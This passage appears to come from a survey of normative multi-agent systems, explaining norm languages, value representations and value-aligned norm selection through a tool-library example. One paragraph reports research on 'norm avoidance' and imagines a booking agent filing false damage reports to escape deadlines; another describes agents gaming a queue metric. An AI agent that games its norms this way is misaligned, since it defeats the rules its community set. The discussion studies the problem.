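| Monday | the log shows the drill as out, with Maya as the last person to take it | Maya is the drill borrower (rule 1) and the drill is on loan (rule 3) | active for Maya |
| Thursday | Maya scans the drill in | her scan is a return (rule 2) and the drill is no longer on loan | discharged |

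If she had not come back by the next Monday, rule 4 would have made the drill overdue and put her in violation. The same would have happened if her scan had arrived at the exact moment the week ended, because de Brito and colleagues give the violation priority in a tie.

If the library replaced its scanner with a camera, only the constitutive rules would change. De Brito and colleagues also connect SAI to NPL, the norm language described earlier, so a community can keep its existing norms and add SAI underneath.

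In this model, a duty belongs to a status and ends when the agent loses that status, which an open community should treat with care. In the rules above, Maya could resign from the library on Wednesday, stop being a drill borrower under rule 1, and owe nothing while the drill was still in her flat. The designers accept that other versions of the model could preserve such duties. The library could also preserve this one by deleting `member(Person)` from rule 1.

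### InstAL

InstAL, a language from the University of Bath, treats an institution as something that responds to a sequence of events. Padget, Elakehal and colleagues (2016), in *InstAL*, distinguish observed events, such as a scan, from institutional events, such as a return. Generation rules lead from observed events to institutional events, and consequence rules state which facts an institutional event adds to the record or removes from it. A simplified version of the library's rules could be:

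```
scan_out(A,T) generates collect(A,T);
scan_in(B,T)  generates return(A,T) if on_loan(A,T);
book(B,T)     generates queue(B,T);

collect(A,T) initiates on_loan(A,T), pow(extend(A,T)),
             obl(return(A,T), week_up(A,T), late(A,T));
return(A,T)  terminates on_loan(A,T);
queue(B,T)   terminates pow(extend(A,T)) if on_loan(A,T);
```

The `obl` entry means that A must return the tool before the event `week_up`, or the violation `late` occurs. The `pow` entry gives A the power to extend the loan, and the last line removes that power when somebody else joins the queue. In InstAL, an event without power has no effect on the record, and an event without permission produces a violation. The language therefore separates power from permission, the two ideas that Sileno finds confused.

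InstAL translates these rules into a logic program and passes it to a solver, which computes "answer sets". An answer set is a set of facts that fits all the rules. Here, each one describes a possible history, with the events in order and the state of the record after each. A designer can use the solver to find a history that leads to an unwanted state. For example, the rules above allow two people to have the same drill on loan. Maya scans the drill out and hands it to Omar, who scans it out again without anyone scanning it in. The record then shows two loans, and a single scan at the locker will end both. To prevent this, the first line needs a condition that the tool is not already on loan.

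The same program can also follow a live system, processing each event as it occurs. Searching all possible histories is harder, because more steps produce more and larger answer sets. Padget and colleagues keep each institution small and join them with "bridge" rules, which let an event in one institution cause an event or a new fact in another. Their main example splits a call for tenders into separate institutions for publication, review, decision and notification.

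### A broken drill and somebody else's scan

Suppose Maya scans in the drill on Thursday, but its motor is burnt out. Under the rules above, this counts as a return, so her duty is over. The library could add a condition to rule 2 so that a scan counts as a return only if the drill works, but a scanner cannot test a motor. The library could instead treat the scan as a "deposit" that becomes a return when the next member confirms that the drill works. Maya's duty would then depend on someone else's report, and she could be counted as late even if she had brought the drill back on time.

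It seems better to keep the rule for what counts as a return and look at what follows from a return. If a return counts as making the tool available, a program using a logic that chains such rules will infer from Maya's scan that the drill is available, and Omar's agent will book a drill that does not turn. The library needs a stronger rule that a tool with a damage report is not available, and a separate norm about damage, under which Maya may have to pay for the motor even though she met the deadline.

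Agents can also seek out exceptions like this. Alcaraz (2026), in *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent*, studies "norm avoidance", in which a reinforcement learning agent finds a way around its norms. In some of his test settings, the agent can itself bring about the circumstance that defeats a norm. If a damage report also suspended the return deadline, a booking agent might learn to file one every Sunday night.

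Now suppose the drill works, but Omar returns it and scans it in as a favour. In SAI, the result depends on whether the norm requires an event or a state. The norm above requires an event, and an agent can satisfy such a norm only through its own act. Omar's scan therefore does not fulfil Maya's duty, and on Monday the program will report a violation even though the drill has been in its locker since Thursday. If the norm required a state, such as the drill being back, anybody could bring it about.

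The main example from de Brito and colleagues has the same feature. When a town centre becomes unsafe, three firefighters each have a duty to evacuate it. Tom places an object on an electronic table and Jim sends a message, and both acts count as an evacuation. Ana does nothing, so she is in violation when the emergency ends, even though her two colleagues have ordered the evacuation. This might be right if the service wants a separate confirmation from each firefighter. For a drill, a state is better because the next borrower does not care who carried it.

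The InstAL version avoids the problem differently. Its second line uses separate variables for the person who scans and the borrower, so anyone's scan counts as the borrower's return.

Establishing who made a scan is harder, because the locker reads only the membership card. The library therefore also relies on an unwritten rule that a scan with Maya's card counts as Maya's act. If she lends Omar her card, his scan discharges her duty even under the strict version. He could also borrow a floor sander in her name, and she would be responsible for returning it.

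### Could regulative norms do the whole job?

Instead of using the word "return", the library could write that a member must have the drill's tag scanned at the lockers within seven days. If it replaced every institutional term this way, it would have no constitutive norms left.

Boella and van der Torre show with an example that such a replacement is possible. One legal system forbids entering a fenced field but permits it if the field is beside a river. Another has a constitutive norm that a fenced field counts as property, an exception for fields beside a river, and a regulative norm against entering property. The same acts are violations in both systems, whatever the physical facts.

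They reply that the two systems differ in how easily people can change them. Making inherited fields count as property takes one new counts-as rule in the second system, and every norm about property then covers those fields. In the first system, somebody has to find and amend each norm separately. They compare this to programming, where a developer can change how a data type works internally without rewriting the programs that use it.

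The Danish legal philosopher Alf Ross made a related argument in 1957, using an invented tribe who believe that anyone who eats the chief's food becomes "tû-tû", and that anyone who is tû-tû must undergo purification. Ross thought the word had no meaning of its own, and that "claim" and "ownership" work the same way in modern law. But Grossi and Jones point out that such a word reduces the number of rules needed. Suppose the library accepts four ways of bringing a tool back, and each has the same five consequences, such as ending the duty and refunding the deposit. Linking each act directly to each consequence would take 4 × 5 = 20 rules, while linking each act to "return", and "return" to each consequence, takes 4 + 5 = 9.

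The equivalence also covers only violations. In the second system, a field beside a river is not property at all, which is different from being property that anyone may enter. If the community later taxed property, the owner of that field would pay nothing, and a system without the concept of property could not express the tax in those terms. Rotolo argues that a statement such as "this piece of paper counts as a five euro bill" can be normative without directly making anything obligatory, because it presupposes an institution that guides behaviour as a whole.

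Conversely, some researchers reduce an obligation to a rule that certain circumstances count as a violation. Alcaraz describes a training method by Neufeld in which the environment labels each situation a learning agent reaches, constitutive norms determine whether those labels amount to a violation, and the agent learns from the result. By contrast, de Brito and colleagues keep constitutive and regulative norms separate and use counts-as only to establish the facts that the regulative norms refer to.

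Each constitutive norm is another rule to write and check. Boella and van der Torre suggest weighing this extra work against how many regulative norms share the same conditions and how often the rules change. If there is only one way to bring a tool back and one consequence, defining "return" turns one rule into two. The definition saves work only when both numbers grow. If the library added a drop-off point at the school, and each return also refunded the deposit and notified the next borrower, the library would need five rules with the definition and six without it.

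## Values: how a program can represent what a community cares about

To apply the library's value of fair access, a program must determine which bookings make access fairer, and how much fairness matters when it conflicts with privacy or care for the tools. *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) acknowledges that making values computable may require simplifying them. A program can attach values to changes, treat values as goals, or break them down into properties it can check, and each method simplifies something different.

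### Labels on changes

*Action-Based Alternating Transition Systems for Arguments about Action* (Atkinson and Bench-Capon, 2007) models a system as a set of states with transitions between them. Each transition results from a joint action, the combination of what all the agents do at the same moment. This suits an open system, where the outcome often depends on more than one agent's choice. If Omar's agent tries to book the drill, the result depends on whether Maya's agent also tries to book it.

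The version with values, known as AATS+V, adds a set of values V and a valuation function:

```
δ : Q × Q × V → {+, –, =}
```

Q is the set of states. For any two states and a value, δ gives + if moving from one state to the other promotes the value, – if it demotes the value, and = if it does neither. Suppose Maya's loan ends on Monday and Omar has been waiting for five weeks. Fair access could then look like this:

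```
q0: Maya has the drill, Omar has waited five weeks
q1: Omar has the drill
q2: Maya has the drill, Omar has waited six weeks

δ(q0, q1, fair_access) = +
δ(q0, q2, fair_access) = –
```

The states have to include Omar's waiting time. If they recorded only who had the drill, Maya's rebooking would start and end in the same state, "Maya has the drill", and δ would give it the same label as an ordinary day in the middle of her loan.

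The labels belong to transitions because the same state can be a gain for one person and a loss for another. For example, ending up with $100 promotes wealth only if you had less before.

An agent uses the labels to build arguments of the form "in these circumstances, we should do this action, which will lead to these new circumstances, realise this goal and promote this value". In an argument for publishing the library's waiting list with names, the value would be fair access. Atkinson and Bench-Capon list seventeen critical questions for challenging such an argument. One is whether the action has a side effect that demotes another value. Here it does, because publishing the names would give members less privacy.

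Whether that objection succeeds depends on the audience, which in this theory means an ordering of the values. An objection fails if the audience ranks its value below the value of the argument it attacks (Bench-Capon and Modgil, 2017, *Norms and Value Based Reasoning*). Omar puts privacy first, so for him the objection succeeds and the list stays private. Ruth puts care for the tools first, then fair access, then privacy, so she would publish the list. Bench-Capon's *Value-Based Argumentation Frameworks* shows that some arguments are acceptable however an audience ranks the values, so members do not always need to settle such differences.

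In the 2007 version, a transition has a + because whoever built the model put it there. *States, goals and values*, a later paper on the same approach, treats this as a limitation and replaces δ with rules that connect values to goals. The library's rule might be:

```
affects(fair_access, Before, After, +)
   if holds(longest_waiter_has_tool, Before, false)
   and holds(longest_waiter_has_tool, After, true)
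```

Omar can now dispute the rule itself, for instance by arguing that need should matter more than waiting time.

*Towards a Formalisation of Value-based Actions and Consequentialist Ethics* (2024) points out that AATS+V also cannot express whether a value has reached a necessary level. For example, a loan to Omar gets the same + whether the library was already nearly fair or Maya had kept the drill all spring.

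### Goals that depend on context

*Value Engineering for Autonomous Agents* (Montes, Osman and colleagues, 2023) objects to treating values as labels that programmers assign to options. Following Schwartz, it holds that a value stays the same across situations but motivates different goals in each. At work, gender equality might mean equal pay and career advancement for equal work, while at home it might mean an even division of chores. Each goal is the value's grounding in one context, a statement of what the value means there in terms that a program can observe.

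These goals can be met to different degrees, so Montes and colleagues use fuzzy logic, in which a statement can be anywhere between false (0) and true (1). They suggest measuring economic equality with the Gini index, which is 0 when everyone has the same amount and approaches 1 as one person gets everything.

The library could ground fair access in the goal of sharing the drill evenly among the members who asked for it. Suppose four members asked for it over eight weeks. Maya had it for five weeks, another member had it for two, a third had it for one, and Omar never had it. The Gini index is 0.5, so the goal is satisfied to degree 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. If two of Maya's weeks had gone to Omar, the index would have been about 0.19 and the degree about 0.81.

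A threshold represents how important a value is to an agent. An agent that cares a lot about fair access might have a threshold of 0.7, and would try to change the bookings if fair access were at 0.5 but not if it were at 0.81. An agent with a threshold of 0.4 would do nothing in either case. Thresholds supply the "necessary level" that AATS+V lacks, but they don't determine what an agent should do when two values are both below their thresholds and raising one would lower the other.

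Context can change the goal as well as the threshold. After a storm, fair access to the ladder might mean that nobody with a leaking roof waits more than a day, so an even share would be the wrong thing to measure.

Someone still has to choose the measure, and Osman (2025) notes in *Value-Aware Multiagent Systems* that income inequality alone has the Gini index, the Palma ratio, the Theil index and many other formulas. Her group is working with Hospital del Mar in Barcelona on a way to learn the formula from people. Doctors mark whether the treatment in each patient case promoted, demoted or did not affect each of four values of medical ethics, and an algorithm then searches for the formulas that best fit their answers. The doctors' marks are much like the labels of AATS+V, except that here they serve as evidence for a definition instead of replacing one.

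### A taxonomy that ends in checkable properties

*Modelling Human Values for AI Reasoning* (Osman and d'Inverno, 2024) represents abstract values and the concrete properties that ground them in one structure, called a value taxonomy. The taxonomy is a triple (N, E, I), where N is a set of nodes, E is a set of edges from more general nodes to more specific ones, and I assigns each node an importance, which may be undefined. Some nodes are only labels, such as "fairness" or "reciprocity". Others are properties that a program can check, and these can appear only at the ends of branches. A node may have several parents, so "equal treatment" can come under both "equality" and "social justice".

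A taxonomy for the library might be:

```
fair access (0.75)
├── taking turns (0.9)
│   └── p1: the tool goes to whoever has waited longest (0.9)
├── even shares (0.6)
│   └── p2: members who ask for a tool have it equally long (0.6)
└── priority for need (0.75)
```

The members chose only the numbers for p1 and p2. The other numbers follow from the rule that a parent's importance must be an average of its children's. "Priority for need" has no property yet, so the published procedure gives it the average of its neighbours, although nobody in the library has discussed it.

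To judge how well the library's behaviour fits the taxonomy, a program multiplies the importance of each property by its degree of satisfaction and takes the average. If four loans in ten went to whoever had waited longest, and shares were even to degree 0.5, the score would be:

```
(0.9 × 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.5) / 2 = 0.33
```

The formula divides by the number of properties, not their total importance, so even a perfectly fair library would score only 0.75. A community that gave all its properties low importance would score badly however well it behaved. This makes scores hard to interpret and to compare between communities.

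Osman and d'Inverno developed the model partly through uHelp, an app for finding help with everyday tasks. Single parents in Barcelona understood fairness as balanced give and take, so that nobody could keep asking for help without ever offering any. This did not suit a community that supports older people, who mostly ask for help and seldom volunteer, so fairness there came to mean dividing the work evenly among the volunteers. The taxonomy kept "fairness" as its top label and gained a branch for this second meaning. Each community can set a branch's importance to zero if it doesn't apply.

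The ratio in the paper's formula for give and take is inverted. A member satisfies the formula by asking for help more often than offering it, which is what the parents wanted to prevent. An advantage of the method is that readers can find such a mistake in a written property, which they couldn't do with the word "fairness" alone.

Separating the meaning of a value from its importance also makes it easier to see what people disagree about. *Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) represents a society by one shared grounding and several value systems, each held by a different group. Ruth and Omar could agree on how to measure fair access and still disagree about how much it matters. If they disagreed about the measure, the library would learn very little from comparing their rankings.

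### Preferences, goals, utility functions and norms

Programmers often use something simpler in place of a value. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (Smart, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) reviews 94 papers on aligning AI with human values, drawn from work that cites four influential papers on training models with human feedback. Of the 94 papers, 79% did not define or describe values, and 82% used preferences as a stand-in.

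A preference is a tendency to choose one thing over another, for whatever reason. In March, Omar stopped trying to book the drill because it was never free. A program that learned from the booking log would infer that he didn't want it, and might move him down the queue. The log reflects the unfairness, so a program cannot work out what would be fair from the log alone.

An agent can reach a goal, but the psychologist Kurt Lewin wrote that fairness guides what a person does and is not something the person tries to "reach". If the library wrote fair access as the goal "Omar gets the drill", the program would mark it complete after his first loan and stop checking, and Maya's agent could resume rebooking every week. Montes and colleagues avoid this by making their goals persistent, so the program keeps evaluating them.

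A utility function gives every outcome a single number, and a rational agent is supposed to make that number as high as possible. Suppose an engineer defined fair access as the total usefulness of all loans. Maya is renovating a flat and would get more use out of the drill each week than Omar, so the program would keep lending it to her and record a high score for fair access.

A norm specifies what particular people should do in particular circumstances. If the library's program defined fair access only by the seven-day return norm, it couldn't judge whether members were fairly sharing a new workbench that they use on the premises. Nobody borrows the bench, so one member could occupy it every weekend without the program detecting anything unfair. Fair access still applies to the bench, even though the members haven't yet written a norm for it.

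### One scale or several

Monism is the view that everything good is good because of one underlying value, such as happiness. Strong monists think this value comes in units, so one could in principle measure any two outcomes on the same scale. Pluralists hold that several things are good in themselves. Smart and colleagues found that 90% of the papers in their review treated values as measurable and 87% used some form of utility maximisation, which they regard as a commitment to monism that authors seldom state.

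Measuring one value requires fewer assumptions than measuring several together. The library can measure fair access by counting weeks of waiting, without deciding how many weeks are as bad as one neighbour finding out what Omar borrowed. It has to decide that only if it wants to add fair access and privacy together.

A ranking avoids the addition, but it loses information about amounts. Suppose the library could show names on the waiting list for one hour a week, with a small loss of privacy and a large gain in fair access. Omar ranks privacy first, so under his ranking he must refuse, no matter how small the loss or how large the gain. Bench-Capon and Modgil acknowledge that their method also compares only the most preferred value on each side, so two lower values together can never outweigh a higher one. They leave degrees of promotion and comparisons between sets of values to further work.

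Weights can represent both, but they need more information than people usually give. Osman and d'Inverno report that three doctors at Hospital del Mar readily agreed on an order for the four values of medical ethics, with justice first. They add that a program can easily translate an order into numbers. That is true, but the choice of numbers can determine the result. Suppose a change costs one unit of privacy and gains one unit each of fair access and care for the tools:

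| Weights for privacy, fair access, care | Total | Decision |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 4, 3, 2 | –4 + 3 + 2 = +1 | accept |
| 10, 3, 2 | –10 + 3 + 2 = –5 | refuse |

Both sets of weights match Omar's ranking. If he has given only the ranking, the program decides for him when it picks the weights.

For a small community, it seems safer to measure each value separately, set a minimum level for each, and use weights only where members are willing to say how much of one value they would give up for another. Members would then have to settle some conflicts themselves, which is slower but makes it clear who decided.

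### Thin and thick representations

A harsher criticism is that a label such as "fairness" is too vague to guide anyone. Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *Full-Stack Alignment*, make this criticism of both preference orderings and what they call "values-as-text", which are plain statements of principle with no added structure. In their example, an AI system is told to be helpful, and a student asks it for the answers to a take-home exam. Giving the answers helps the student pass, refusing helps the student learn, and explaining the concepts does some of each. The word "helpful" doesn't settle which to do, so the system may interpret it differently each time. In an open system, each agent could also choose the interpretation that suited its owner.

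Edelman and colleagues also object that a preference ordering doesn't record reasons, and neither do the rankings in AATS+V. Omar's ranking shows that he puts privacy first but not why. If he dislikes the named waiting list because a neighbour once teased him about the floor sander, the library could give out numbered tickets, so that everyone could check the queue without seeing who was in it. A program that had only the ranking would treat the case as a conflict between two values and choose one of them.

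One proposal is a family of "thick models of value", which record why people hold a value, how it relates to their other values and what it means in social life. They also limit what counts as a value, excluding slogans and passing cravings. One existing method, by Klingefjord and others, uses a language model to interview people about what they would pay attention to when deciding a difficult case, such as how ChatGPT should respond to a Christian girl who is considering an abortion. People who began with a Bible quotation went on to mention considerations such as whether the girl could talk to a mentor with more life experience. Participants then judge whether someone would become wiser by moving from one such value to another, and the method combines their judgments into a "moral graph". In a representative sample of Americans, 89% considered the process and its result fair, even if their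 own value did not win.

A thicker entry for fair access might be:

```
value:       fair access
attend to:   whether anyone goes without while others have a second turn;
             whether a new member can get a tool as easily as an old one
because:     every member pays for the library
replaces:    "first come, first served", which favoured members
             whose software books fastest
checked by:  share of loans that go to whoever has waited longest
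```

Osman and d'Inverno's taxonomy already has structure and checkable properties, but it has no place for the lines marked "because" and "replaces".

Edelman and colleagues concede that thick models are still mostly theoretical and have few implementations. People also may not recognise them reliably. Smart and colleagues classed 66% of the papers in their review as thin and 3% as thick, but their annotators agreed on this classification only about 53% of the time.

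A thick entry would give members grounds for changing the checkable property when it stopped working. The library would still need such a property, since it has only a clock and a log. Suppose members' agents learned to join the queue for every tool months in advance. Nearly every loan would go to whoever had waited longest, so measured fairness would be close to perfect, but someone who joined the library in June could not get a drill until autumn. With only the last line of the entry, the program would report no problem, but the line about new members would give the newcomer grounds to complain.

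## When a norm serves a value: stated and measured links

The members of the tool library adopted the seven-day limit because they expected it to promote fair access. A program choosing between that limit and a fourteen-day one needs something more exact, namely each norm's alignment with the value. Alignment is the degree to which having the norm in force promotes the value. In one line of research, people state this degree for each norm and an optimiser picks the best consistent set. In another, a program simulates the community under each norm and measures the results.

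### Stating the link

*Moral Values in Norm Decision Making* (Serramia, Lopez-Sanchez and colleagues, 2018) requires a number between −1 and 1 for every pair of a norm and a value. A norm gets −1 if it totally demotes the value, 0 if it has no bearing on it, and 1 if it totally promotes it. The regulator has to supply all these numbers, and the method doesn't prevent incoherent ones, such as 0.8 for permitting an action and −0.3 for requiring it.

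Serramia, Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues (2023), in *Encoding Ethics to Compute Value-Aligned Norms*, instead derive the numbers from people's judgements of the actions that the norms regulate. For each action and value there are two judgements, both between −1 and 1:

- α⁺ is how praiseworthy it is to perform the action;
- α⁻ is how praiseworthy it is not to perform it.

A negative number means the choice is blameworthy. The two judgements cannot have the same sign, since it would make no sense to praise somebody both for doing something and for not doing it. But they don't have to be exact opposites. For example, picking up somebody else's litter may deserve praise even if walking past it deserves no blame.

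A promotion function turns the judgements into a number for the norm. The version that Serramia and colleagues propose is linear:

```
obligation:     (α⁺ − α⁻) / 2
permission:     k × (α⁺ − α⁻) / 2     (k is between 0 and 1)
prohibition:   −(α⁺ − α⁻) / 2
```

The regulator chooses k. With k = 0, permissions have no effect on any value, and with k = 1 they count as much as obligations.

Suppose the action is rebooking a tool right after returning it, while somebody else is waiting. For fair access, the library's members rate doing this −0.8 and refraining 0.4. A norm that forbids it then promotes fair access by (0.8 + 0.4) / 2 = 0.6. A norm that permits it demotes fair access by 0.3 if k is 0.5.

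### Choosing a set of norms

To compare norms that serve different values, the method needs a weight for each value. In one suggested scheme, the lowest-ranked value gets a weight of 1, and every other value gets 1 more than the total of those below it. If the library ranks privacy first, then fair access, then care for the tools, the weights are 4, 2 and 1. A norm's score is the sum of its promotion numbers, each multiplied by the weight of the value:

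| Candidate norm | Privacy (×4) | Fair access (×2) | Care (×1) | Score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A: no rebooking while somebody waits | 0 | 0.6 | 0 | 1.2 |
| B: show names on the waiting list | −0.8 | 0.5 | 0 | −2.2 |
| C: show only ticket numbers on the waiting list | 0 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.8 |
| D: photograph each tool on its return | −0.1 | 0 | 0.7 | 0.3 |

The program then looks for the "sound" set of norms with the highest total. A sound set has no conflicting norms and no redundant ones, such as a rule about returning ladders next to an identical rule about returning all tools. Here B and C conflict, so the problem is:

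```
maximise     1.2 A − 2.2 B + 0.8 C + 0.3 D
subject to   B + C ≤ 1
             A, B, C and D are each 0 (leave out) or 1 (adopt)
```

The library should adopt A, C and D, for a total of 2.3. This example can be solved by hand, but the general problem is NP-hard, which means that nobody knows a method that solves every large case quickly. In practice, a commercial solver averaged less than five minutes on the hardest test problems with 5,000 norms. Serramia and colleagues had public consultations in mind. By November 2017, the French website Parlement et Citoyens had collected 1,411 proposals for articles of law, many of which might overlap or conflict.

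In an example from 2023, agents walking across a town find litter in their way. The values are civility, with a weight of 2, and timeliness, with a weight of 1. A duty to clear litter from one's path scores 0.3, while a duty to clear all the litter one can see scores 0, because the extra civility takes too much time. Permission to kick the litter aside scores −1.

### Weights or rankings

The 2018 version also gives each norm a cost and the community a budget. Suppose the library's volunteers have time either to delete old loan records every month, which fully promotes privacy, or to follow five small norms about wiping ladders and coiling cables, each of which fully promotes care for the tools. The privacy norm scores 4 and the five small norms score 5 together, so the program would select the small norms even though the library ranks privacy highest.

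Serramia, Lopez-Sanchez and Rodriguez-Aguilar, in *Value-aligned AI*, call such norms "mediocre" and trace the problem to addition itself. Larger weights would only raise the number of mediocre norms needed to outweigh a better one. They also consider the promotion numbers hard to find and a likely source of bias. The 2018 weights had the further weakness of including a random component to prevent ties, so chance could decide which of two values mattered more if nobody had ranked them.

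In *A Qualitative Approach to Composing Value-Aligned Norm Systems* (2020), the same three researchers, Serramia, Lopez-Sanchez and Rodriguez-Aguilar, had already built a version without numbers. People state only which values each norm promotes, and the method turns a ranking of values into a ranking of sets of norms in three steps.

1. The program groups the norms by the value they promote, and ranks the groups in the order of the values.
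2. It ranks the individual norms with a method called lex-cel, which counts how often each norm appears in the top group, then in the next, and so on. It compares the counts as one compares words in a dictionary, so a later count matters only if all the earlier ones are equal.
3. It ranks sets of norms in the same spirit. Any set with the top-ranked norm comes above any set without it, and among sets that share their best norms, the one with more of the next best is higher.

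For four of the library's possible norms, the second step gives:

| Norm | Privacy | Fair access | Care | Rank |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ticket numbers on the waiting list | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Delete old loan records | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| No rebooking while somebody waits | 0 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| Wipe the ladder | 0 | 0 | 1 | 4 |

No number of ladder norms can now outweigh the deletion of loan records. Serramia and colleagues also show how to translate the ranking into a linear program, so the same solvers can find the best sound set.

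Like a ranking of values, this ranking of norms doesn't include amounts, and the 2020 version can't represent harm either. People would mark the named waiting list as promoting fair access but could not record its harm to privacy. *Value-aligned AI* suggests labels for several degrees of promotion and demotion. The library would need these labels before it could use the method on its waiting list.

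### The European Values Study

In 2023, Serramia and colleagues tried the weighted method on answers from the 2017 European Values Study, a large survey repeated every nine years. They considered two values, religion and permissiveness, and two actions, adoption by homosexual couples and justified divorce. The candidate norms permitted or prohibited each action.

The weight of religion in a country was the share of respondents who called religion important in their lives, and the weight of permissiveness was the share who did not. The judgements of adoption came from answers to the question whether homosexual couples are as good parents as other couples, rescaled to run from −1 to 1. Religious respondents' answers gave the judgement for religion, and the other respondents' answers gave the judgement for permissiveness. For divorce, the judgements came from a question on whether it can be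 justified.

| | Sweden | Albania | Czech Republic |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Weight of religion | 0.31 | 0.72 | 0.22 |
| Weight of permissiveness | 0.69 | 0.28 | 0.78 |
| Adoption, judged by religion | 0.44 | −0.64 | −0.09 |
| Adoption, judged by permissiveness | 0.61 | −0.58 | 0.12 |
| Divorce, judged by religion | 0.56 | −0.33 | 0.01 |
| Divorce, judged by permissiveness | 0.76 | −0.18 | 0.32 |
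| Score for permitting adoption | 0.56 | −0.62 | 0.07 |
| Score for permitting divorce | 0.70 | −0.29 | 0.25 |

The score for permitting adoption in Sweden, for example, is 0.31 × 0.44 + 0.69 × 0.61 = 0.56. The program recommended permitting both actions in Sweden and the Czech Republic and prohibiting both in Albania.

Serramia and colleagues conclude that a ranking of values is not enough, because societies also interpret the same value differently. Swedish respondents who valued religion were more favourable to both adoption and divorce than Albanians who did not. The point is fair, but the values barely affect the scores, because weighting each group's average answer by its share of respondents and adding the results gives the average answer of the whole sample. Grouping respondents by height would have produced practically the same scores. The example is therefore, in effect, an opinion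 poll on adoption and divorce. Testing the link between norms and values would require asking people what religion or permissiveness implies about adoption, separately from whether they hold that value themselves.

### Measuring the link by outcomes

Sierra, Osman and colleagues (2021), in *Value alignment*, compute the link from what happens when the norm is in force. Like Atkinson and Bench-Capon, they model the world as states and transitions, and they treat a norm as a change to the transitions. For example, payday without taxes leads to a state in which you have your whole salary, and a 20% income tax changes this to a state in which you have 80% of it.

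A preference function, written Prf(s, s′), gives a number between −1 and 1 for how much an agent prefers state s′ to state s with respect to one value. The preferences belong to a particular agent, so a community also has to decide whose to count. A path is a sequence of transitions, and the alignment of a norm with a value is the average preference over all the transitions of all the paths that are possible under the norm:

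```
              sum of Prf(s, s′) over every transition of every path
alignment = ---------------------------------------------------------
                        total number of transitions
```

There are usually far too many paths to list, so the program samples some at random and gives them all the same length.

For the tool library, let the state be the share of booking requests that the library met that month, and let the preference be the change in that share. Suppose the program samples two paths of two months under each limit:

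```
seven-day limit
   path 1:   0.4 → 0.6 → 0.7      changes: +0.2, +0.1
   path 2:   0.4 → 0.5 → 0.4      changes: +0.1, −0.1
   alignment = 0.3 / 4 = 0.075

fourteen-day limit
   path 1:   0.4 → 0.4 → 0.3      changes:  0,   −0.1
   path 2:   0.4 → 0.5 → 0.4      changes: +0.1, −0.1
   alignment = −0.1 / 4 = −0.025
```

The seven-day limit is aligned with fair access, while the fourteen-day limit is slightly misaligned. Sierra and colleagues call the difference between the two alignment figures, here 0.1, the relative alignment of the norms.

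With preferences of this kind, only the first and last values of each path matter, because the changes along a path add up to its last value minus its first. A path of 0.4, 0.9, 0.4 contributes as much as a path of 0.4, 0.1, 0.4, although in the second case hardly anybody could borrow a tool for a month. The alignment measured for a lasting improvement also falls as the period gets longer. If the share rises from 0.4 to 0.7 in two months and stays there, alignment is 0.3 / 2 = 0.15 after two months but 0.3 / 12 = 0.025 after a year.

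The formula allows other preference functions. *Value-Alignment Equilibrium in Multiagent Systems* (Montes and Sierra, 2020) uses one for equality that depends only on the state an agent arrives in. For the library, the equivalent could be twice the share of requests met, minus 1. The path through 0.9 would then average 0.3, and the path through 0.1 would average −0.5. This function seems better for a service that people use every week, since a bad month matters even if the next one makes up for it.

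Sierra and colleagues tested their formula on a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Each gains 6 if both cooperate and 3 if both defect. If only one defects, that player gains 9 and the other gets nothing. The norms were no tax, a flat tax of one third, and an incremental tax that took 5 from a gain of 9, 3 from a gain of 6 and nothing from a gain of 3. They then compared four readings of "equality", which ranged from preferring equal totals to one that hardly counts as equality, preferring more for oneself regardless of the other player.

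Under the egalitarian definition of the value, the incremental tax was the best norm whenever one player always made the same choice and the other chose at random. Under the selfish definition, it was the worst of the three norms for the first player when that player always cooperated. When both players chose at random, no norm was better than another under any definition. The tax's ranking therefore depends on both how the value is defined and how the players behave.

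### A simulated tax system

Sierra and colleagues evaluate existing norms. Montes and Sierra (2021), in *Value-Guided Synthesis of Parametric Normative Systems*, use alignment to search for the best numbers to put in a norm, such as a tax rate or the size of a fine. The results below come from the extended version of that work, *Synthesis and Properties of Optimally Value-Aligned Normative Systems* (Montes and Sierra, 2022).

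The simulated society has 200 agents with random amounts of wealth between 0 and 100. Ten of them always try to evade tax. In every round the program sorts the agents into five equal groups by wealth, collects taxes into a common fund, adds 5% and pays the fund back out. Four norms govern this:

1. a tax rate for each wealth group, as a fraction of wealth;
2. the share of the fund that each group receives;
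3. the probability of catching an evader, which cannot exceed one half;
4. the fine that a caught evader pays on top of the tax.

Montes and Sierra grade only the state after the last round, from −1 to 1, rather than comparing successive states. They define alignment as the average grade over many simulated histories. For equality, the grade is 1 minus twice the Gini index, the inequality measure used earlier for loans of the drill. For fairness, the grade rises from −1 when no evaders end up in the poorest group to 1 when all of them do.

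Montes and Sierra used a genetic algorithm to search for the best numbers. It started with 100 random sets of norms, tested each on 500 histories of ten rounds, combined the more successful sets and repeated the process. They ran it with four targets: equality, fairness, the two grades multiplied together, and the lower of the two alignments.

| | Equality | Fairness | Product | Lower of the two |
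| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tax rates, poorest to richest group (%) | 20, 29, 26, 35, 27 | 1, 30, 37, 72, 66 | 2, 79, 56, 65, 59 | 4, 60, 74, 33, 58 |
| Shares of the fund, poorest to richest (%) | 20, 22, 19, 26, 13 | 2, 23, 42, 24, 9 | 2, 28, 25, 35, 10 | 3, 37, 35, 16, 9 |
| Chance of catching an evader | 44% | 45% | 31% | 45% |
| Fine | 61% | 56% | 77% | 85% |
| Alignment with equality | 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.71 | 0.74 |
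| Alignment with fairness | −0.28 | 0.93 | 0.88 | 0.74 |

The norms for equality tax every group at a fairly similar rate, so richer agents pay more in absolute terms. They then divide the fund roughly evenly. The final Gini index is about 0.025, which is close to perfect equality. But in the sample history that Montes and Sierra plot, most of the evaders finish as the richest agents.

The norms for fairness keep evaders poor through taxes and redistribution. The last two norms, which govern how many evaders are caught and how much they are fined, hardly differ between the first two columns. Evaders who escape detection rise into the richest groups, so the program taxes those groups at around 70% and sends the money to the middle, where most agents are honest. It also pays almost nothing to the poorest group, so evaders who have fallen into it stay there. Honest agents in the richest and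 poorest groups face the same taxes and payments as the evaders.

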